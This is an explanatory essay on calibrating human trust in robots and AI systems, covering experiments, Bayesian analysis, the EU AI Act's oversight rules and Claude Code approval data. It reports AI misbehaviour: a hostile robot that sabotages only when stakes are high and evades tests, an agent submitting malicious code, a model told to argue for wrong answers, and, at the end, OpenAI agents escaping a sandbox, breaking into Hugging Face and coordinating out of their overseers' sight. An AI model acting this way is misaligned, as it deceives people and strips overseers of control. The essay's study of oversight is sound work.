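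The difference did not persist, as it should have if one dishonest act had turned players against the robot permanently. Perhaps players had already taken revenge, or softened when the robot later chose the harmless weapon. Retaliation is also an imperfect measure of distrust, because a player may forgive a robot without believing its next promise. In the final questionnaire, players who had received an apology still trusted the gloating robot less than the clumsy one (2.9 against 3.5 out of 7).

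Players could tell whether the robot had attacked them on purpose only from what it said. A machine that means harm could therefore avoid some of the consequences by calling its attack a mistake. Sebo and colleagues warn that a robot that disguises one kind of failure as the other may mislead people about its abilities and intentions.

Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, compared a selfish robot with an incompetent one. Online participants searched a maze for coins alongside the humanoid robot Pepper. They earned most if both partners put their coins into a team score, but the team got nothing for a round if either contributed nothing. After three good rounds, Pepper either chose to share but had found no coins, or found several and kept them. The team lost equally in both cases.

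The selfish robot lost more moral trust, and people were less willing to work with it again. But Nagy found no difference in how much people trusted the two robots' performance, even though only the selfish one was still finding coins. People may have let their opinion of the selfish robot's motives affect their opinion of its skill, or they may have judged both robots by what they did for the team.

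After each bad round, Pepper apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or kept silent. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a later journal article on this work, reports that compensation was the most effective response, raising trust and willingness to collaborate and reducing discomfort. One of the selfish robot's explanations was that it had found a lot of coins and wanted to keep them, which could only confirm a suspicion of bad motives.

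But the compensation consisted of messages, such as a promise to add some of its points to the player's or the team's score. The incompetent Pepper found no coins in any of the last four rounds, so it had none to give. The experiment therefore shows that people like an offer of compensation, but it provides less evidence about what happens when a robot pays. A payment would be better evidence of good intentions if a selfish robot would be unwilling to make it, but a hostile robot waiting for a better opportunity would readily give up a few coins.

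In a laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed through incompetence or lack of integrity. Similarly, players in Sebo's game retaliated most against a robot that gloated and then denied the attack. These results differ from those of Kim's first experiment, probably because the applicant in the film might have been innocent, while Sebo's players had just seen their ships freeze.

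### What 20 good repairs can show

The asymmetry between skill and intent is partly a matter of probability. Suppose the woman with the wheelchair thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her robot is a poor repairer, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that it is a good one, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time. She then sees 20 successful repairs in a row. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to apply to odds:

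new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if the suspicion is true / chance of the record if it is false)

A 10 per cent suspicion is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying 1/9 by (0.70/0.95)²⁰ gives about 0.00025, so her suspicion falls to about 0.025 per cent, or one chance in 4,000.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot is hostile, meaning that it does ordinary repairs as well as a good robot and will sabotage the chair only when the stakes are high. A hostile robot and a good one are equally likely to produce the same record. The odds that the robot is hostile are therefore 1/9 × (0.95/0.95)²⁰, which is still 1/9, so her suspicion stays at 10 per cent. Another thousand ordinary repairs wouldn't change it. The Beta model of trust doesn't distinguish the two cases and would raise her trust equally in both.

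The result depends on the hostile robot never sabotaging an ordinary repair. If it had a 5 per cent chance of sabotaging each one, 20 repairs without sabotage would lower her suspicion from 10 to about 4 per cent. If instead it never sabotaged an ordinary repair and was too skilled to make honest mistakes, 20 flawless repairs would raise her suspicion to about 24 per cent, because a good robot would probably have made at least one mistake by then.

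The 10 per cent in the example is also an assumption. Nothing in the robot's record supports it, and it would be far too high for an ordinary commercial robot without a specific reason for suspicion, such as evidence that somebody had tampered with its software. Machines can act against people, and an AI agent has already tried to get malicious code past a volunteer maintainer. But she can't estimate from one such case how likely her own robot is to be hostile.

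### When is it rational to refuse help?

A 10 per cent chance of hostility may or may not be a good reason to refuse, depending on what she stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the chance that the robot is hostile and would use this repair to harm her. Let *B* be what she gains from a good robot's help compared with her next best option, and *L* what she loses, compared with the same option, if the robot is hostile. Accepting is better on average when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. Rearranged, this gives a limit:

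accept when *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

| Loss compared with gain | Highest acceptable chance of hostility |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

If a fall in the road would be 20 times as bad as the wait for the technician, the limit is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, accepting would bring her an average gain of 0.9*B* and an average loss of 2*B*, so she should refuse, even though the robot has a perfect record and is probably harmless.

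Nine in ten people who refused for this reason would have turned down a good robot, which is disuse if judged by the outcome. A researcher who knew that all the robots in an experiment were harmless might call these refusals irrational, even though each person had acted sensibly on what she believed. To tell sensible refusals from foolish ones, the researcher would have to ask people how likely they thought the robot was to harm them and how much they thought they could lose.

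The limit depends on her alternatives. If the technician has retired and nobody else can mend the chair, a working wheelchair may be worth ten times as much to her as saving a few days' wait. *L* is then only twice *B*, and the limit rises to 33 per cent, so she should accept the repair even though her opinion of the robot has not changed.

It also matters whether a hostile robot would do harm on a particular job. A robot that is waiting until the stakes are high would probably mend a torn armrest properly, so a user could safely give it that job if it had no access to the brakes. But the good repair would not be evidence of what the robot would do to the brakes.

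The rule is easy to abuse, because someone can justify almost any refusal by imagining a large enough loss. If the loss is 10,000 times the gain, a one-in-10,000 suspicion is enough to justify refusing. One safeguard is to treat the alternative with the same suspicion. The human technician might also be careless or malicious, and if he could cause the same fall, only the robot's extra risk counts against it.

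### Can a test reveal intent?

She can't learn anything about a patient, hostile robot from ordinary repairs, because it knows that the stakes are low. She would learn more by making it believe that the stakes were high. For example, she could pretend that she was going to ride a chair down a steep hill the next morning, leave the robot alone with the chair, and have a mechanic inspect it before anyone used it.

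Suppose a hostile robot would fall for this trap half the time and the mechanic would always find the damage. One clean inspection would halve the odds that the robot is hostile, lowering her suspicion from 10 to about 5.3 per cent. A second would lower it to 2.7 per cent, below the 4.8 per cent limit. If the robot fell for only one trap in ten, she would need eight clean inspections to get below the limit. If it recognised every trap, clean inspections would not lower her suspicion at all. The calculation treats each test as independent, which is optimistic, because a robot that sees through one staged hill ride will probably see through the next.

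A failed test would not prove hostility either. Good robots also botch 5 per cent of repairs, so if the mechanic found a loose brake and couldn't tell sabotage from clumsiness, her estimate of the chance that the robot was hostile would rise to about 54 per cent. She would have ample reason to refuse its help, but poor grounds for accusing it or its maker.

She could also check the work without trying to discover the robot's intentions. If a brake test caught nine in ten acts of sabotage before they hurt her, her expected loss would fall by 90 per cent. Ignoring the cost of testing, the limit would then rise from about 5 to 33 per cent. But a hostile robot may know about the test and damage something else.

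Kox and colleagues recommend that robots state their goals and priorities before a task begins. People could then decide, before they were in danger, whether to follow a robot like theirs, which openly put speed ahead of safety. This would not help with a hostile robot, which could claim whatever priorities its owner wanted to hear.

### Does help lose value when an enemy offers it?

People sometimes think less of an offer simply because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and his colleagues demonstrated this during the Cold War by asking Americans about a plan to reduce nuclear weapons. People thought the plan less favourable to the United States when they believed it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, than when they believed it came from President Reagan.

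Some of this discount is sensible. An adversary presumably offers what suits it, so its offer is a reason to look for a catch. But the acceptance rule already includes that suspicion in *p*, as a risk of sabotage, and it would be a mistake to count it again by valuing the repair less. If the woman with the wheelchair valued the repair at half its real worth because she disliked the robot, she would halve *B*, and her limit would fall from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent. At a 3 per cent chance of hostility, she would then refuse help that she ought to accept.

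The experiments that changed only the label on medical advice or a software fix do not show reactive devaluation of machines, because nothing in them suggested that the machine was hostile. A patient can doubt an AI's empathy without thinking of it as an enemy. Sebo's experiment does not show it either. The robot was an opponent that had just broken a promise, but it never offered the players anything they could turn down.

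People would plausibly devalue a hostile machine's offers as they do a hostile government's, but testing this would take a different experiment. Researchers could have a robot cheat some players deliberately and fail others by accident, then offer both groups the same trade, with its full value visible and guaranteed by the experimenter. Neither group would have a hidden catch to fear, so if the cheated players rejected the trade more often, they would be reacting to who had offered it. They might still be taking revenge, so the researchers would also need to ask them what they thought the trade was worth.

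## How can trust be matched to what a machine deserves?

If the woman with the wheelchair simply trusts the robot more, she will accept more good repairs and more bad ones, and if she is simply warier, she will refuse more of both. To end up better off, she has to trust the robot more when it is going to do a job well than when it isn't. Researchers have tried to help people do this by showing them a machine's confidence, its reasons or its record, by warning them, and by making them think for themselves first.

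### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judge how well people place their trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. A customer's trust is well calibrated if she expects a robot to do about 90 per cent of its repairs safely and it does.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a company has three robots, which do 65, 80 and 95 per cent of repairs safely, and a customer expects 78, 80 and 82 per cent. She is right on average, but her resolution is poor because her trust varies by only 4 percentage points while the robots' capability varies by 30. She would therefore hardly mind which robot did the repair.

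Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. If a robot replaces armrests almost perfectly but fits brakes badly, a customer whose trust has high functional specificity would let it replace only the armrests. If her trust also had high temporal specificity, she would trust the robot less on a day when its camera was dirty. The Beta model of trust has little temporal specificity once the robot has a long record, because one new result barely changes the tallies of successes and failures.

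Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust in machines, though they say the idea needs more research. They cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of an automated system's failures when the system's reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent.

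### Counting errors of reliance

A made-up example shows how to count the errors. A machine answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A person working alone gets 70 per cent right, whether or not the machine got the same question right. For each question, she either accepts the machine's answer or sets it aside and works out her own. Two users do this differently:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
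| Right machine answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong machine answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 2 |
| Machine answers set aside | 18 | 58 |
| Own answers that are correct (70%) | 12.6 | 40.6 |
| **Total correct** | **82.6** | **80.6** |

User A relied on the machine too much 12 times and too little 10 times. User B relied on it too much only twice, but rejected 40 of its correct answers. User A did slightly better overall, and both did better than the machine or the person alone.

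The order reverses, and B does better than A, if an accepted machine error does more than 1.2 times as much harm as one of the user's own errors. It may do more harm because nobody has checked the work, so a fault is discovered only when the brake fails. If each accepted machine error counts as 10 units of harm and each of the user's own errors counts as 1, A's total is 120 + 5.4 = 125.4 and B's is 20 + 17.4 = 37.4.

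When the machine's errors count 10 times as much as B's own, however, even B trusts it too much. If she ignored it completely, she would make 30 errors of her own, for a total loss of only 30. At that ratio, an answer is worth accepting only if the chance that it is wrong is below 3 per cent, but 2 of the 42 answers she accepted were wrong, which is nearly 5 per cent. Using the machine helps her only when its errors count less than 6.3 times as much as hers.

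Experimenters need to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, because a single score for trust or accuracy would hide the difference. If a method raises both rates equally, it has made people more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Showing the machine's confidence

If a machine attaches a confidence score to each answer, people can accept the confident answers and check the others. But AI systems are often overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) therefore tested whether people can learn to correct for this. In each of 50 trials, 200 online participants saw a burst of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour was more common, and its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence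 score could help them.

One group had an overconfident AI, which typically reported about 88 per cent confidence when it was right and 50 per cent when it was wrong. At first these participants judged it correctly 55 per cent of the time and accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they judged it correctly 87 per cent of the time and accepted only 19 per cent. People had more difficulty when the researchers reversed the confidence score, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group 44 per cent failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the others.

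A confidence score can therefore be useful even if it is too high, as long as it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones and people learn whether each answer was right. Both conditions were unusually favourable here. Someone who used the score perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time, and few real confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones so well.

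Knowing which answers are doubtful also helps only if the user can do better than the machine on those questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the example of users A and B, the person does as well on the questions the machine gets wrong as on the others, which is probably optimistic.

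Confidence expressed in words is even less dependable. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), earlier research found that language models were less accurate in English when they expressed certainty. A user who trusted confident-sounding answers more would then be putting more trust in the less accurate ones, as participants with the reversed score did in their first few trials. Making a model hedge is not an easy remedy, since *Referential Uncertainty* also reports that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

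Another method is to highlight the words to which a model gave the lowest probability. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this and two other methods with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and could change their answers. Highlighting affected reliance least of the three methods and worsened people's opinion of the advice. A word can have a low probability because other wordings would fit, even when the facts are not in doubt, so the highlighting may have drawn attention to the wrong words.

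### Giving explanations

An explanation lets people check the reasoning behind an answer, but it can also persuade them of a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 Americans answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from an AI called Theta, whose answers came from GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it had links to sources:

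| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. If half the answers are right, explanations help on balance only when accepting a wrong answer is less than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

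Sources did better because they moved the two figures in opposite directions. People opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, but many who did reported rejecting Theta's answer when it conflicted with what they read. However, the linked pages were real and mostly accurate, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer.

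Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people were more accurate when reading those three. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A more capable model may contradict itself less often when it is wrong, which would remove a useful clue.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for problems too hard for most participants to check. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved each of eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, of which it had solved four. Some participants saw the reasoning trace (the text a model generates before its answer), some saw a summary of the trace, some saw an argument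 that the answer was right, and some saw arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made participants more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. It was also the explanation that participants most often found helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards.

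The figures from Palod and colleagues don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4 per cent, the same as with the two-sided explanation. The summary improved both figures slightly. With only 25 people in each group, chance could also explain why the two-sided explanation did 7 points better on wrong answers than the answer alone. Showing people the case against an answer is sensible but needs a larger test.

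Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easily people can use it to check the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026).

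Explanations sometimes have no detectable effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people's average confidence was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 whether they saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or no explanation. Their ratings of how much they relied on the AI didn't differ either, though such ratings can miss changes in behaviour.

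### Deciding before seeing the answer

If someone commits to an answer before seeing the machine's, she learns something from whether the two agree. Suppose each question has five options, and the machine is right 80 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will agree on about 58 per cent of questions, and when they agree they will be right 97 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the machine will be right only 56 per cent of the time, so those are the answers to check. If she reads the machine's answer first, she may just copy it, and their agreement will mean much less.

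Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for methods that interrupt quick acceptance of a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these methods to medicine and aviation, where checklists and required pauses serve the same purpose. It describes an experiment in which people were less likely to rely too much on an AI when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. But the methods that worked best were often those people found most frustrating, so people may avoid them outside the laboratory.

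*AI Watchdog* reports that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance more dependably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But it also cites a case in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, and three versions of the method did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed especially with participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

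Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave an answer, then saw an AI's prediction and finally its explanation. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by 42 per cent, so a 50 per cent chance of switching would fall to 37 per cent with one more point. This resistance is useful if confident people are usually right, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people by He and colleagues in which those who overestimated their own ability relied on the AI too little.

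Bo and colleagues tried a related method in which the AI gave hints without stating its answer. People became better at sticking to their own answer when they should, but they took much longer. The method might therefore suit a safety decision, such as one about brakes, better than a minor one, such as one about armrests.

### Warning people when reliability changes

A good warning would improve temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes in a machine's reliability over time. Imagine that the repair robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time when its camera is clean and 70 per cent when it is dirty, which happens one day in five. With only a label saying that robots make mistakes, the owner can't tell which days are worse. If she accepts every repair, 10 per cent will fail on average. If a light came on whenever the camera was dirty and she waited until it was clean, only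 5 per cent would fail. The light would have to be accurate, because false alarms lead people to underuse a system.

Evidence about warnings of this kind is scarce for current language models. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, sketched one when AI coding assistants were newer. An indicator would turn yellow or red when a programmer opened a file that used a language or code library the tool did not handle well. One of the 12 programmers who saw the sketch said it would make them more careful, while another worried that it would lead people to reject good suggestions. The study collected reactions to the idea but did not measure whether the indicator changed how much programmers relied on the tool.

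Researchers have tested general warnings more thoroughly. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, only one of the three methods, a disclaimer encouraging people to verify the answer, helped them rely on the AI more appropriately, and only on the logic questions. In general, the three methods reduced useful reliance along with over-reliance, as one would expect from a message that is the same for right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a warning lowered people's stated trust in AI in general but did not reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning.

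Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told every participant that their adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. In one experiment, 128 students discussed five reasoning questions with the language model GPT-4.5 without learning the correct answers. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, yet it still persuaded them 89 per cent of the time in the fifth. Because everybody received the warning, the study can't show whether it had some effect, but it clearly wasn't enough.

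### Letting people inspect a track record

The students behaved differently when they could see the adviser's record. Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations it was always right for some students and always wrong for others, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often the fifth conversation changed the student's answer:

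| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure of, and right about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to how much people followed it. Students in the second experiment said that the reliable adviser was wrong less often than the unreliable one, but they followed both equally. With feedback, they followed the reliable adviser much more than the unreliable one. The last two rows come from a single experiment that assigned students to feedback at random, so they are the best evidence that feedback caused the difference.

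The model usually persuaded people from the start. Feedback therefore worked largely by reducing reliance on an adviser that kept being wrong.

A good record also made people easier to mislead. In the third row, students had been about 95 per cent confident in a correct answer, but after the model had been right four times, it talked two thirds of them out of that answer. They had learned which adviser to trust but not which of its answers to trust, so their trust had better resolution but still too little specificity. Four correct answers in a row are also weak evidence, since an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time will give them 41 per cent of the time.

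All the students had committed to an answer before they talked to the model, but that did not protect them. The conversation itself may be part of the reason. In the experiment with confident students, the model persuaded 42 per cent when it discussed the question with them, but only 17 per cent when it just stated an answer.

The students were also poor at judging why the adviser failed. After the first experiment, those advised by the consistently wrong version rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although it had been told to mislead them. A record of results can show that a machine is often wrong without showing whether its errors are deliberate.

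These experiments exaggerate some of the danger, since few ordinary assistants are wrong every time and most are not instructed to defend false answers. But the students also got better feedback than people usually do. They learned the correct answer within minutes, while someone who takes an AI's advice about money or diet may wait years to find out whether it was good. Just spending time around robots or AI systems does not provide such feedback.

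A published record of a machine's performance could help people judge how much to trust it. For their first study, Wang and colleagues interviewed programmers in 2022, who mostly judged their coding assistants by personal experience. One said it took three good suggestions to build trust and one bad one to lose it, the same ratio as in the illustration of the Beta model. The researchers then showed other programmers a design for a dashboard with statistics such as how often a user had accepted the tool's suggestions for each kind of task. Several thought it would help them set their expectations, but one found the numbers hard to interpret and another feared that employers would use them to monitor staff.

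An acceptance rate, however, measures reliance, so a programmer who accepts everything would see a perfect score. A useful record has to show how the work turned out. For the wheelchair's owner, it would list brake repairs separately from armrest repairs and give the number of wheelchairs still safe several months later, according to someone other than the robot's maker.

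## How does distrust affect the people who supervise AI systems?

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. A supervisor may have to judge hundreds of the system's actions in a day, whereas the wheelchair's owner decides about one repair at a time and can take as long as she likes.

An overseer can approve something she should have stopped, or she can ignore or reject sound output. Distrust may make her worse at telling good output from bad, not just less likely to approve it. In one experiment, people with an alarm they knew to be unreliable were worse at telling real faults from false ones than people with no alarm.

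### Approving what should be stopped

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. It leads people to act on wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine didn't flag them (errors of omission).

In 1998, Mosier and colleagues found errors of commission among airline pilots in a simulator. Every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, though in interviews the same pilots insisted they would only have reduced its power. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman found errors of omission among experienced air-traffic controllers using a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the device missed a conflict, far fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini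 and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance of this sort as a recognised problem in many uses of computer support.

The pilots' interviews are a warning for anyone who chooses overseers by asking how sceptical they are. These pilots would have passed.

### What false alarms and missed faults do to an overseer

An alarm gives information both when it sounds and when it stays silent, and Joachim Meyer, who studies warnings, distinguished people's responses to each. Alarm researchers call acting on the sound "compliance" and trusting the silence "reliance", a narrower meaning than the usual one. People should comply less with an alarm that often sounds for no reason, and rely less on one that often misses faults, checking for themselves instead.

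Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are separate. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. They pressed a key when the gauge's reading left a permitted range, which took some mental arithmetic to judge. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials.

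One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were right in 60 per cent of trials. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Correct when it sounded | Correct when silent | Time to report a failure | Joystick error |
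|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 131 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.42 s | 98 |
| Missed failures | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.88 s | 182 |
| False alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.91 s | 243 |

(The paper's text gives the first two joystick errors the other way round, but it also describes the perfect alarm as an improvement, so the figures were probably swapped.)

The alarm that missed some failures affected students as Meyer's distinction predicts. When it sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. They didn't trust it when it was silent, so they kept checking the gauge and caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. Their joystick work suffered because they were looking at the gauge.

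False alarms damaged how students responded both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. Students took 1.69 seconds to react to a genuine alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Their distrust also seems to have spread to the alarm's silence, because they watched the gauge even when no alarm sounded, although the alarm never failed to sound when it should have and they had been warned only about false alarms.

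Distrust did not stop the supervisors from accepting false alarms. They accepted 35 per cent of them, and also rejected 7 per cent of genuine alarms.

The experiment had only about eight people in each group, and the difference in joystick error between the two faulty alarms could be chance. Few real alarms are wrong 40 per cent of the time. The alarm prone to false alarms also sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the noise itself may have distracted people. However, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) similarly found that how often the alarms were false affected the precautions people took during silence, but the alarm's misses hardly affected how they responded when it sounded.

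As well as taking up time with false alarms, an over-sensitive monitor may therefore make someone who oversees an AI system slower to act on real alarms and worse at the rest of her job.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

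- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under the EU AI Act, when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

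Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore does not yet bind anybody. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

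Critics argue that people can't do what such rules ask. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the role, and that their presence makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. The duty to remain aware of automation bias is easy to criticize, since Jones and colleagues told all their students that the AI adviser might be wrong and it still persuaded most of them to give wrong answers. Pilots in two-person crews have also shown as much automation bias as pilots working alone. This raises doubts about the rule on confirming matches, although the Act requires separate checks and crew members don't check alerts separately.

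A defender of Article 14 could argue that it already forbids the arrangement Green criticises, because it first requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. A company would break that rule if trained people could not catch its system's errors. But Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so a company could comply on paper with an overseer who catches very few.

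Working conditions also seem to affect how much people over-rely on machines. Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Making people think before they see the machine's answer can also reduce over-reliance, though not in every experiment. These results suggest that Article 14's requirement is difficult but possible to meet, and that an organisation can't meet it by telling staff to be careful.

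Even a mediocre overseer adds some protection. If she stops half the harmful decisions that get past every other check, half as many people are harmed. The benefit disappears if the company cites her presence to justify using a system that makes twice as many harmful decisions.

### How often people approve a coding agent's actions

Coding agents provide some of the best figures on everyday oversight, because their software can record each request for permission and the user's answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

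The 93 per cent figure doesn't prove that anybody approved something harmful. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who approves 930 of the 1,000 may have refused all five dangerous ones or none of them.

Anthropic also studied how users' habits change with experience. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that by about 750 sessions this share was over 40 per cent, and that interruptions had risen from about 5 to about 9 per cent of turns.

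Experienced users thus seem to stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. This could be better supervision, since users can click "approve" without looking but have to notice something before they interrupt. But an agent that no longer stops to ask probably takes more actions per turn, so users could interrupt more turns while questioning a smaller share of its actions. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to add an instruction.

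The figures also don't show that experience makes any particular person more trusting, because people who dislike the agent probably give up long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that manual approval is the default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

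Anthropic concluded that people give AI models less freedom than the models can handle, but it was measuring its own product, and it benefits when customers let the agent do more. Outsiders can't check the conclusion against the company's logs. But Anthropic also published the 93 per cent figure, which reflects badly on its main safeguard.

The company's answer to approval fatigue was to let a second AI model decide on most risky actions. A fast filter looks at each one and errs on the side of blocking it, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by the agent in its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had done something dangerous that the user had not authorised:

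| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 dangerous cases, the full system's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic recommends the system for people who would otherwise approve everything, but advises against replacing careful human review with it when the stakes are high.

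### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gave their overseers good reason to distrust them. The company was testing how well the agents could exploit flaws in software. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), they got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's employees had not directed the agents to do this and did not know about it for several days, so a stop button would have been no use during that time.

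Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public.

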